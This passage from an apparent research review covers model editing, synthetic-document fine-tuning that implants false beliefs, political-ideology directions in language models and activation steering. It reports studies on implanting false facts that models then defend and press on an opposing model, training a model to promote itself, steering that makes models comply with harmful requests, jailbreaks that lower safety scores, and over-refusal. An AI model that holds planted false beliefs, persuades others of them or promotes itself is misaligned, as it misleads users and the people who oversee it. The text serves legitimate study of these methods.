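−Σ ln P(new answerᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ) ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term rewards values that produce the new answers. The second penalises large shifts, more heavily when a row's key points in nearly the same direction as the key of a fact that should stay. This similarity is dᵢ, so the penalty for a row with dᵢ = 0.9 is weighted 1.9 times as heavily as for a row with no overlap. The third term discourages incompatible values for rows whose keys are close, since sᵢⱼ is large for those pairs. If the planned values still don't produce the intended answers, the program doesn't make the edit.

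Huang and colleagues report that their method improves both propagation and preservation by at least 7.0%. Gains near that minimum would still leave many wrong answers. The method also depends on a list of what should change and what should stay, which it builds with logical rules and prompts, so errors in the list will lead to wrong edits.

### More updates, and updates tied to their wording

Consistency gets harder to maintain as updates accumulate. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) arranged facts from economics, physics, history and biology in hierarchies, from broad concepts down to specific cases. They then updated 13 models, with 1 billion to 123 billion weights, using up to 10,000 examples at a time. They compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, an unlearning method they adapted to replace old facts with new ones.

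Edits tended to spread too far, especially from broad concepts, whereas ReLearn's changes mostly failed to spread far enough. As the number of examples grew, the updates could contradict the model's other knowledge, which Luo and colleagues call consistency collapse. Answers about history were harder to change than those about some other subjects. GPT-4o generated the hierarchies, and the benchmark questions had four fixed options. Luo and colleagues also asked open-ended questions. On these, ReLearn better preserved the models' general performance, while editing was more aggressive but worked with little data. If edits to broad economic claims spread in the same way, editing a general claim about how minimum wages affect employment would be riskier than editing the current level of one country's minimum wage.

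Sometimes an update also takes effect only in the setting where the model learned it. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on whole passages, then asked them about individual facts. The later a fact appeared in the passage, the worse the models recalled it. One measure of overlap with the right answer fell by up to 56%.

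When Zhou and colleagues put the text that had come before the fact back in front of the question, the probability of the right answer almost recovered, even though that text didn't contain the answer. The models had stored the fact but tied it to the preceding text. A model trained on an article about an inauguration might name the new president's spouse when a user pastes in the opening paragraphs, but not when the user only asks the question.

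Their explanation is that training strengthens the link between the next word and everything the model is attending to, including words unrelated to the fact. Splitting the passage into separate sentences helped a little with later facts but hurt earlier ones, perhaps because pronouns lost their referents. Training on paraphrases made recall worse throughout. Penalizing the model for predicting differently from the last few tokens than from the full passage did help, reducing the dependence on context by 45.2%.

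A locality test would not detect this failure, because an edit that works only after one particular paragraph changes hardly any other answers and so would score well.

### When nobody can fill in the table

The last two rows of the president table have no settled answer, and for many edits most rows are like that. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that editing faces an old philosophical problem of how a rational person should revise their beliefs when new information contradicts some of them. Under the classical theory, from 1985, the person should give up the beliefs that explain and inform least, but philosophers have never agreed on how to decide which beliefs those are.

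One of their examples is an edit stating that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. Logic requires only that their nationalities match, so a test can't specify what probability the model should give to "Obama is American". Denying a true fact usually leaves the replacement fact open in the same way. If an edit states that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, it doesn't determine where the prime minister does live.

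Hase and colleagues also point out that the right conclusion depends on the model's other beliefs, as it did for the economist who read a study of job losses. Editing requests also usually omit the source of the new claim, although a person would treat a census report and an anonymous post differently. Even experts may not be able to say exactly what should follow from an edit. If biologists learn that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, they should revise their estimate of the probability that it is venomous, but they could reasonably disagree about the new figure.

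The developer changing a chatbot's answer about the minimum wage has the same difficulty. The chatbot has probably learned that in 1994 David Card and Alan Krueger reported no loss of fast-food jobs after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. If it is edited to say that higher minimum wages eliminate many jobs, it could describe that study as flawed, as an exception, or as valid only for small increases. Each choice leads to different answers about economic methods, other studies and other states. The instruction to change one answer doesn't specify which choice is correct, so two testers could give the same edited model very different precision scores without either making a mistake.

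This argument applies only to the open rows. The other rows have settled answers, because under any reasonable standard the edit should change the president's party from Democratic and leave the capital the same. Hase and colleagues think that editing is necessary and want a clearer standard for it. They also doubt that every language model has beliefs to revise, since a model may imitate many authors with different views, and an edit doesn't specify whose view it should change.

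### A test against an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues created a small artificial world in which they controlled how facts depended on one another, so they could calculate what ought to follow when a fact was changed. They took people, places and relations from Wikidata, a public database, and generated a corpus in which, for example, where someone studied made certain occupations more likely. A model with 83 million weights, trained on this corpus, learned more than 90% of the artificial world's 100,000 facts.

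Their ideal reasoner is a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by counting evidence. If n_o is the number of sentences that give object o for a person's place of study, the probability of o is

P(o) = (1 + n_o) / Σ (1 + n), summed over all possible objects

To find the probability of an occupation, the reasoner averages over the places where the person may have studied:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

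Suppose that 70% of people from school A are architects and 30% are politicians, while at school B the shares are 10% and 90%. If someone attended A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, the probability that they are an architect is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. After an edit that makes B 95% likely, that probability falls to 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.13. The best guess should therefore change from architect to politician, even though the edit is only about the school.

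Hase and colleagues made their edits with rank-one LoRA and checked 5,000 test cases. The model always gave the new answer to the edited question, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when an edit changed the ideal reasoner's best guess about a dependent fact, the edited model's answer matched the new guess only 1% of the time. For example, one edit gave the writer Grace Stone Coates a new university, which in this world changed her most likely occupation from "Hollywood producer" to "politician", but the model's answer about her occupation didn't change to match.

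The model also failed at simple logic. After learning the claim about Coates's university, it didn't accept a sentence stating that the claim was true. But it had handled such sentences badly before the edits too, so editing isn't the only cause. The model was tiny, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better. The 1% figure comes from one editing method in one artificial world, and no such calculation is available for the real world. Still, it shows that an edit can leave a model's answers about other people almost unchanged and yet fail to change the answers that should follow from the new fact. A locality test that counted occupation as unrelated to education would even have scored keeping the old occupation as a success.

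### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Another approach is to write out the consequences. In synthetic-document fine-tuning, a developer describes a world in which the new fact is true, including the fact's background and consequences. A language model turns this description into thousands of articles, textbook passages and reports, and the developer trains the target model on them. If the new fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the developer can specify whether the length of the year has changed. This lets the developer choose what follows from the new fact, but it doesn't answer the philosophical question of what ought to follow.

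In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with prompting and AlphaEdit. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, and used three measures of how deeply they had implanted each one. One measure, generality, is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that depend on it only indirectly. For instance, a model given the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven and account for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

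Robustness is whether the belief survives a challenge. To test this, the researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the implanted fact, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. For the third measure, internal representation, they used probes to test whether the model's activations for the implanted claim resembled those for true statements.

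AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one piece of the story without connecting it to the rest, and making more edits per claim didn't consistently help. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it is designed for facts with a short subject and object, and these facts were whole narratives that the researchers had to break into single sentences. Prompted models used the facts in indirect tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents used most of the facts in indirect tasks and also defended them when challenged, sometimes by trying to persuade the opposing model. Giving one such model up to about 1,200 tokens to reason before answering didn't consistently weaken its belief. The scores exclude answers that the judge found ambiguous, so users may find the beliefs somewhat less consistent than the scores suggest.

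The false facts hardest to implant were those that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across the 24 facts, the probability the original model gave to the false version predicted fairly well how deeply training would implant it. A stricter probe distinguished most false facts from true ones, but it missed all the implanted events dated after the model's training data and three of the five plausible earlier ones. A new president who took office after the training data ends should therefore be among the easier facts to implant.

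The models did not weigh evidence as an ideal reasoner would. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions instead of invented ones did not change how strongly the models believed them. Even labeling every document as false had little effect, except on the most implausible claims.

### Depth and reach

A belief that a model uses in reasoning will affect more answers than one it merely repeats. Some of these wider effects are the purpose of the edit. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on the new law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, which is a sensible consequence.

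Training also had effects that did not follow from the implanted fact. One model, trained to believe that an ALS drug had done well in trials, mentioned the drug when a user asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced these irrelevant mentions by mixing in ordinary web text and starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag, so that the model learned to bring up the subject mainly after the tag. Neither step weakened the belief much, though the models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before training. Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 also reduced the irrelevant mentions but weakened the belief.

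In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents to give Qwen3-14B unusual habits, such as promoting itself. The documents mentioned invented companies and people, and after training the model also began to treat unrelated fictions as real. When it had to complete a sentence with "real" or "fictional", the probability of "real" rose from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter and from 3% to 53% for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*. A forced choice between two words doesn't show that the model would tell a user that Harry Potter exists.

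Two remedies reduced this drift but somewhat weakened the intended change. A tag like the one Slocum and colleagues used cut the average probability of answering "real" for well-known fictions from 52% to 26%, but it also weakened the trained habit. Nutter and colleagues propose grafting, which is training the model on the documents before post-training, then adding the resulting weight change to the finished model. In a test with five false facts, grafting avoided 73% of the drift on invented names, but the belief score fell from 93 to 82.

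Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model to accept whatever fact a developer places in a special field of its prompt. They used documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact placed in that field. After training on 10,000 facts, Qwen3-8B acted on 86% of new facts in simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. It also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones. But when challenged, it abandoned the supplied facts more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact. It was also weaker on events after its training data, such as a new president, because it tended to attribute them to the prompt rather than to its own knowledge.

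These results support only a loose trade-off between depth and side effects. The methods that produced the most robust beliefs also did the most damage, but changes to the training removed much of that damage and left most of the belief in place. So a good part of the side effects comes from how developers train the model and isn't necessary for a deep belief. However, the evidence is mostly about isolated facts. Slocum and colleagues say they did not test connected systems of belief or normative views, and a position on the minimum wage can involve both.

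## How political positions are represented and linked

Changing a model's answer about the minimum wage may require altering something the model also uses for its answers about taxes, trade unions and abortion. People's opinions on these subjects are correlated, and models learn from text that people write.

### Why opinions come in packages

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) called the tie between a person's opinions "constraint" and defined it in two ways. Static constraint is how well an observer who knows one of a person's opinions can predict the others. For example, someone who opposes a larger Social Security programme probably also opposes steeply progressive income taxes. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a person who changes one opinion will feel bound to change others.

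Logic accounts for only a little of the linkage between political opinions. For example, nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance. More of the linkage comes from broad principles that people use to argue for several opinions at once, and still more comes from society. People pick up opinions in packages and often know that two of them go together without knowing why. The packages can also change. By the 1960s the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

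Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a sample of the electorate. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, the average association between two domestic issues was 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public. The average association between an issue and party preference was 0.39 for the candidates and 0.11 for the public. Voters who favoured more welfare services tended to be keener on tax cuts, a combination that would have surprised a politician.

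Politicians, journalists and activists write much more about politics than the average voter does. A model trained on their text may therefore have learned to link issues more tightly than most people do.

### A direction for left and right

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) tested whether three models with about 7 billion weights represent the left-right ordering as a direction. They prompted each model to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians and recorded the activations of its attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. Llama 2 has 1,024 of them. For every head, they trained a probe to predict the politician's place on a standard liberal-conservative scale, which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress:

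predicted position = θ · x

Here x is the head's activations and θ is the direction the probe learns. For politicians left out of training, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true positions in all three models. Shuffling the positions reduced the correlation to about 0.15. Probes that could also learn nonlinear relationships did hardly any better, which supports the idea that the relationship is linear.

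Kim and colleagues tested whether the probes had only picked up what the models had memorised about famous politicians. They applied the probes, without retraining, to prompts about 400 news outlets. The predictions still correlated with independent ratings of the outlets' slant, at 0.72 to 0.80.

They then added the directions to the models' activations while the models wrote statements on nine issues. Steering shifted the statements on all nine in the intended direction, even though the probes were trained on politicians' overall positions and not on any single issue. It worked most reliably on immigration and abortion and least reliably on free speech and trust in science. It also shifted Llama 2's statements about the 2023 strike by American car workers, which happened after the model's training data ended. But the effect was far from exact, with a correlation between steering strength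 and the slant of the text of 0.61 for Llama 2 and below 0.4 for the other two models.

A simple formula shows what this means for a developer who wants to change one answer:

answer on issue i = bᵢ s + uᵢ

In this formula, s is a left-right score that all issues share, bᵢ is how strongly issue i depends on it, and uᵢ is what the model has learned about that issue alone. If b is 0.8 for the minimum wage and 0.7 for rent control, changing s by 1.25 moves the wage answer by one point and the rent answer by 0.875. Changing only u for the minimum wage would not change the rent answer.

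Some evidence suggests that models have such issue-specific parts. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports two types of neurons in four models, one that affects the stance on many political topics and another that affects a single topic. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues learn separate directions for several political dimensions, because a single axis can mix up different concepts. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered a model along directions like those of Kim and colleagues. The effects carried over well to detecting political bias but less well to simulating how people vote, and Zhang takes this as a sign of several partly separate structures. A developer therefore has reason to look for a part specific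 to the minimum wage, but changing that part could still affect other positions.

### A partisan direction before and after alignment training

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a partisan direction with much more data. She ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the post-trained version of Meta's model, and trained a probe at each layer to predict the author's party. At layer 18 the probe had a cross-validated AUC of 0.935, meaning it would score a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time. When she asked the model to name the party, it was right for only 64.4% of the tweets.

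At the same layer, a direction made by subtracting one party's average activations from the other's reached an AUC of only 0.715. Two reasonable methods can therefore produce noticeably different partisan directions.

Tam amplified the probe's direction towards each party while the model continued 150 political prompts. One prompt began "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would". When steered left, the model predicted long-term benefits for workers and cited a study by the Economic Policy Institute. When steered right, it put the cost at about $1,200 a year for the average family and cited the libertarian Cato Institute.

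On other prompts, steering moved the answer in the wrong political direction. When Tam steered the model to the right on repealing Obamacare, it produced a warning about higher costs for people with pre-existing conditions. When she steered it to the left on adding judges to the Supreme Court, it produced a made-up quotation in which Barack Obama called the idea a "grave threat" to democracy. Steering also changed answers about the best places to move to, with Portland and Seattle on the left and Oklahoma City and Omaha on the right, but had no clear effect on advice about cars. Tam gives examples rather than counts, so it is unclear how often steering failed or affected answers to nonpolitical questions.

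Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, then asked how alignment training, her term for post-training, affects this structure. She gave 84 prompts to Llama 3.1 8B before and after this training. Most were openings of sentences about politics, history or science, and a few concerned everyday matters such as cooking a steak. For each prompt, she measured how strongly the probe's direction was present in the layer-18 activations, with positive scores on the Republican side. Scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253 before the training and from −0.011 to 0.388 afterwards, so the range shrank from 1.753 to about 0.4. Before the training, the model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege"; afterwards, it called the topic complex and set out arguments on both sides.

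Tam also used a sparse autoencoder to find five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration. Before alignment training, these features were active on some of the 84 prompts. One, for social-justice advocacy, was active on prompts about abortion and, more weakly, on prompts about healthy breakfasts and buying a car. After alignment training, all five features had zero activation on every prompt.

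Adding the features by hand had different effects on the two models. With the anti-Biden feature strengthened, the earlier model generated text calling federal diversity programmes "a joke". The aligned model's text stayed neutral, even though strengthening the feature changed the score by 1.46, more than three times that model's whole range.

Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to what the model writes. There is good evidence that the structure remains, because the probe that separates the parties so well was trained on the aligned model. But some connection must remain too, since amplifying the full direction changed the same model's answers in her earlier experiments.

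The comparison of ranges is weaker evidence. The probe learned its direction only from the aligned model, so Tam cautions that the earlier model's scores can't be read as left or right without a separate probe for that model. Their wide range may partly reflect nonpolitical differences. Prompt format may matter too. In the earlier paper the aligned model continued sentences as plain text, but in the later one it replied like an assistant, which suggests a chat format. If every prompt ended with the same chat markers, activations read at those markers would be similar whatever the subject, and this alone would narrow the range. Both papers also study a single small model.

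Even in the aligned model, the score doesn't measure only politics. It averaged 0.169 on balanced text, which is on the Republican side. Much of this offset came from a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. The feature that contributed most was for numbered points and formal citations, a style more common in the Republican tweets that activated it most. A developer who pushed the score to zero to make the model neutral might partly be changing how it formats its answers.

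### The measured lean depends on the test

Developers judge a model's politics from its answers more often than from its activations, but different tests of the answers can give conflicting results. Many studies use forced-choice questionnaires such as the Political Compass, which ask the model to agree or disagree with a list of statements. These studies usually find that chatbots lean left. Tam argues that this result may be an artefact of the format, because a model can't reply that there are good arguments on both sides.

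A questionnaire can also exaggerate a weak preference, because a tester who records only the more probable answer scores a 51% probability of "agree" the same as 99%. Conversely, a model that ignores the statements and answers at random will tend to score near the centre, which can be mistaken for a centrist position. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) hypothesises that the smallest models' apparently centrist scores often arise in a similar way.

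The left lean can persist even with open-ended prompts, which avoid the forced choice. Without steering, Kim and colleagues' models wrote statements that were liberal on average, though the prompts ended with "I believe that", which encourages the model to take a side. In the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5 still usually gave only left-leaning arguments. So Tam's explanation probably accounts for at most part of the left lean.

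A third kind of test compares the help a model gives to opposing sides. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and another to argue for the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rated whether each model answered both requests with similar depth, engagement and quality of evidence. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of cases, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

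The choice of grader seems to have made little difference to the ratings of even-handedness, although a company that grades its own model has an obvious conflict of interest. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual ratings, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another on 85%. The choice of test matters more, and Anthropic acknowledges that very different measures of political bias might give quite different results.

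A fix can therefore succeed on one test and fail on another. Suppose a chatbot leans left on a questionnaire, and its developer trains it to present both sides of political questions. Its open-ended answers may become balanced, but it may still pick the same side when a user demands a one-word answer. Another chatbot could agree with every left-leaning statement on a questionnaire and still get a perfect score for even-handedness by writing equally good essays for both parties.

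The minimum-wage developer would face the same problem. After a successful change, the chatbot should tell a user who asks directly that a higher minimum wage eliminates many jobs. But it should presumably still write a persuasive essay for a campaigner who wants a higher minimum wage, because the developer didn't ask for that to change. A test of paired essays should therefore detect no change, even though a test of direct answers should detect a large one.

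### Training for truth can shift politics

A developer can also change a model's politics without meaning to. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) examined whether rewarding truth alone would favour one political side. They studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training so that the chatbot learns to give high-scoring ones.

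One study trained reward models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, on each of four sets of true and false statements: everyday facts, school science, claims drawn from Wikipedia, and questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. Each of the 12 resulting models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. In 11 of them, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score, and the gap was usually larger in larger models.

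Fulay and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the lean. The first was that the training data contained political claims. They found such content in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. The second was that the reward models had picked up on style. For instance, if false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to text containing it. To test this, they trained a simple model using only runs of up to three words. It showed a similar lean for the dataset of everyday facts but not for the other three, so style may explain one of the four results.

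Other explanations are possible. The left-leaning statements might more often be true, but many of them are about what the government should do, which facts alone can't settle. GPT-3.5 wrote all the pairs and may have made one side's statements more convincing. The underlying models may also have learned from their original training text to associate a careful, factual tone with left-leaning positions. It is also uncertain whether the reward models learned truth at all. Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that had seemed to detect truth until the sentences included negations.

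*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that the aims of alignment rest on values that correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. This might help explain why Fulay and colleagues also found a left lean in reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. The argument is less convincing for models trained only on true and false statements about subjects such as school science.

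Later work supports the part of the result that concerns model size. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave language models the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that matches German voters with parties, and found that larger models leaned further left. But they didn't vary how much the models had been trained for truth, and no one appears to have directly replicated the link between that training and political leaning.

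The lean also differed by topic. In a regression across the 12 combinations, the reward models leaned furthest left on labour unions, by 0.23 points of reward, but leaned right by 0.15 on the death penalty and by 0.03 on taxes. On the minimum wage they leaned left by only about 0.01. A developer who trains a chatbot to be more accurate should check its politics issue by issue, because an average could hide shifts in opposite directions.

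### Side effect or part of the position

Suppose the developer changes the chatbot's answer about the minimum wage, and the chatbot also starts giving answers that oppose rent control. The second change is strictly a side effect, but it could arguably be treated as part of what the developer asked for.

A position usually comes with reasons. If the chatbot now says that a higher minimum wage eliminates jobs because employers hire less when the law raises the price of labour, then by similar reasoning landlords would offer fewer homes when the law lowers rents. Converse described such broad principles as a glue that holds many specific opinions together. A chatbot that used the argument for wages but rejected it for rents would seem inconsistent unless it could explain the difference. If the developer had asked for "a conservative view of the minimum wage", the word "conservative" would already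 refer to a package of opinions.

Converse thought that packages of political positions come more from society than from reasoning, and the temperance movement's shifting alliances show how much these packages can depend on their time. Kim and colleagues found a direction that moved a model's statements on abortion along with eight other issues, but no argument about employment leads to a conclusion about abortion. An economist can also believe that a higher minimum wage reduces employment and still support it because she thinks better pay for the remaining workers is worth the lost jobs.

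The argument for calling changes in related answers a side effect is stronger when the request is about a factual claim. Correlations in a model's training text help predict what a stranger who opposes the minimum wage thinks about rent control, but they don't show that someone who changes her mind about the minimum wage would, or should, change her mind about rent control. If every correlated change counted as part of the request, a developer could excuse almost any change that spread from one political answer to another.

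The developer can decide in advance whether the answer on rent control should also change by stating the reasoning behind the new answer. If the reasoning is a general argument against price controls, the answer on rent control should change somewhat too. If it is based only on studies of employment after wage increases, the answer on rent control should stay the same. Neither kind of reasoning justifies changing the chatbot's answer on abortion.

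## Turning political concepts up or down inside the model

Steering changes a model's activations while it answers, and developers can adjust the strength of the change. For example, they could make a chatbot lean slightly or strongly towards saying that a higher minimum wage eliminates many jobs. In tests, however, strengthening one political concept has often changed answers about others.

### Finding a direction and adding it

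The simplest steering direction v is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of answers, such as ones that assert large job losses and ones that deny them. Anything else that differs between the sets also goes into v. If the answers asserting job losses quote more statistics, the steered answers will probably quote more statistics too. A developer using a sparse autoencoder instead picks an existing feature by its label, so the label has to be accurate.

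The developer also has to choose a layer. To compare steering methods in *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) searched the layers from about a quarter to four fifths of the way through each model, because earlier research had found steering more effective in the middle layers. A program then replaces the activations h at the chosen layer with h + αv, where α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model the other way. The program can do this at every token, including those in the user's question, or only at those in the reply.

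Suppose v has length one and α is 4. A sentence about the minimum wage might have a reading of 3 along v, and a sentence about soup a reading of 0.1. Steering raises these to 7 and 4.1, so the soup sentence now has a higher reading than the wage sentence had originally. Another operation, ablation, removes the direction instead of adding to it:

h ← h − (h · v)v

Ablation subtracts 3 from the wage sentence's reading and only 0.1 from the soup sentence's, so it changes little where the concept was absent. But it can only remove whatever the direction carries, and can't push the model towards the opposite position.

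### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Esin Durmus and colleagues, was the first detailed test of how steering affects political answers. They chose 29 features, most of them related to social bias or political ideology, from a dictionary of millions for the model Claude 3 Sonnet. They steered with one feature at a time, at strengths from −20 to 20, and gave every steered model the same tests. MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, measured general ability. BBQ measured nine kinds of social bias, and another set of multiple-choice questions measured the model's positions on abortion and immigration.

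For all 29 features, the model's ability held up fairly well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that range. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example using a feature for awareness of gender bias and the prompt "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model produced several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At strength 5, it used "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female profession. At strength 12, its output left out the nurse and rambled about men in elementary teaching.

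Within the safe range, steering had large effects on political answers. The table shows how much the share of anti-abortion and anti-immigration choices changed as the strength rose from −5 to 5. Anthropic writes these changes as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points, because it describes a fall from 25% to near zero as a 25% decrease.

| Feature | Anti-abortion choices | Anti-immigration choices |
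|---|---|---|
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing ideologies | −47 | about −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 (from 32% to 50%) | +24 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | not given | +3.9 |

The effects of the left-wing feature are unsurprising, because an ideology covers many issues. The pro-life feature is more troubling for a developer who wants to change only one answer. It moved answers about immigration more than five times as far as the feature chosen for that subject did, although it doesn't appear to be active in text about immigration. A developer who looked only at the texts that activate the feature would not have expected this.

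The comparison with the immigration feature is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the appendix, that feature responds to the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers. An article that rebuts this idea also mentions it, so strengthening the feature may bring up the subject without making the model agree. The result shows that the feature's label was a poor guide to its effect, but Claude 3 Sonnet may still have had a direction that would have changed only its answers about immigration.

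Strengthening political neutrality also moved both sets of answers to the right, because the model had started below 50%. Anthropic treats 50% as neutral, although random answers to two-option questions would also score 50%.

The tests of social bias also gave surprising results. At steering strengths between −5 and 5, the feature for awareness of gender bias raised measured gender bias by 10% and measured age bias by 13%. Anthropic suggests that gender bias rose because the steered model focused so much on gender that its answers scored as biased.

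Two other features had broad effects, which could be useful to a developer who wants less bias of every kind. One represented neutrality and impartiality, the other multiple perspectives, and strengthening either tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias in BBQ. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 lowered measured age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, while accuracy on the test held steady. Strengthening the impartiality feature slightly reduced accuracy.

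### Prompts were about as specific

Durmus and colleagues also tried to produce the same changes with prompts. They wrote five prompts about abortion and five about immigration, each describing a person with a particular view. Switching from the prompt "You generally support abortion rights" to the one beginning "You generally oppose abortion" raised anti-abortion choices from 12.8% to 83.0% and anti-immigration choices from 16.3% to 51.5%. Immigration answers therefore moved half as far as abortion answers, compared with 43% as far with the pro-life feature.

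The wording of the prompts mattered a lot, though. Between the prompts for strongly supporting and strongly opposing abortion rights, anti-abortion choices rose by 55 points and anti-immigration choices by only 7.6, or 14% as much. The effect on immigration was smaller mainly because the strong-support prompt produced anti-immigration choices 41% of the time, versus 16% for the milder version. There is no obvious political reason for that difference.

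Anthropic describes prompting and steering as comparably specific, but regards this finding as preliminary. The choice of prompts also favored steering. A prompt that describes someone who opposes abortion can also change the model's answers on other issues, because political opinions often go together, as Converse described. An instruction to give a particular answer about abortion, without describing a person, might have changed the model's answers about immigration less.

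Anthropic lists other limits. The study covered 29 features out of millions and five sets of test questions. Multiple-choice answers may not reflect what the model would write in an essay, and ten samples per question left noise in the results. The program steered the user's question as well as the reply, which may have changed how the model understood the question. Anthropic didn't compare features with directions made from contrasting examples, and it suggests that a larger dictionary might give more specific features. Claude 3 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to the size of such effects in current models.

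### Steering for one purpose, testing for many

Siu and colleagues extended this approach to 17 datasets covering harmful requests, bias, invented facts, reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and behaviour towards users. They tested five steering methods, two that use ablation and three that add a direction, on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In each experiment, they steered the model for one purpose, such as reducing bias, and measured everything else before and after.

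They summarise the side effects in one number, which they call entanglement:

entanglement = √[ (1/N) Σ (score after − score before)² ]

N is the number of datasets outside the target, and scores are percentages. With 16 such datasets, entanglement is √(1,600/16), or 10, if the share of left-leaning answers changes by 40 points and nothing else changes. It is also 10 if all 16 scores change by 10 points. Improvements and losses of the same size raise entanglement equally, so a developer still has to look at the separate scores.

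Reasoning scores hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2%. The largest side effects were in moral and political judgement and in social behaviour, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, where degradation reached 76%.

Steering that had nothing to do with politics could also change a model's political answers. Siu and colleagues steered models to stop contradicting the documents they were given, then measured political leaning with the pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements that Fulay and colleagues had used. Gemma became more left-leaning and Llama more right-leaning. The shifts were largest without a safeguard that rejected steering directions if they changed answers to ordinary instructions too much. A developer therefore can't assume that a side effect seen in one model will go the same way in another.

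The methods differed greatly in their effectiveness relative to the damage they did, which Siu and colleagues measured by dividing effectiveness by entanglement. The best method for making models comply with harmful requests scored between 6.0 and 9.4, depending on the model. For reducing invented facts and contradictions, no method scored above 1.7, and several scores were negative. Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative score means that the steering made the target behaviour worse. *SteeringSafety* didn't target a political position, but *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which covers 67 behaviours, also found widespread and often asymmetric side effects.

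### Protecting the neighbouring behaviour

A developer can name a neighbouring behaviour and try to protect it. Goyal and Daumé included this in their study of models that refuse too many harmless requests. They gave the steering methods examples of harmful requests that the model should go on refusing. One method went further. It computed a direction f for mistaken refusals and a direction r of length one for justified refusals, then removed the part of f that lay along r:

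f′ = f − (f · r)r

The new direction is at right angles to r, so moving the activations along it doesn't change the reading on r. The minimum-wage developer could keep the reading on rent control unchanged in the same way.

Across five methods and four models, the safety score on plainly harmful requests changed by −0.10 to +0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a jailbreak preceded the same requests, the score fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 0.05 to 0.30. It fell by 0.09 to 0.25 with the method that used the orthogonal direction, so keeping one reading constant evidently didn't protect everything the model needed to recognise a disguised request.

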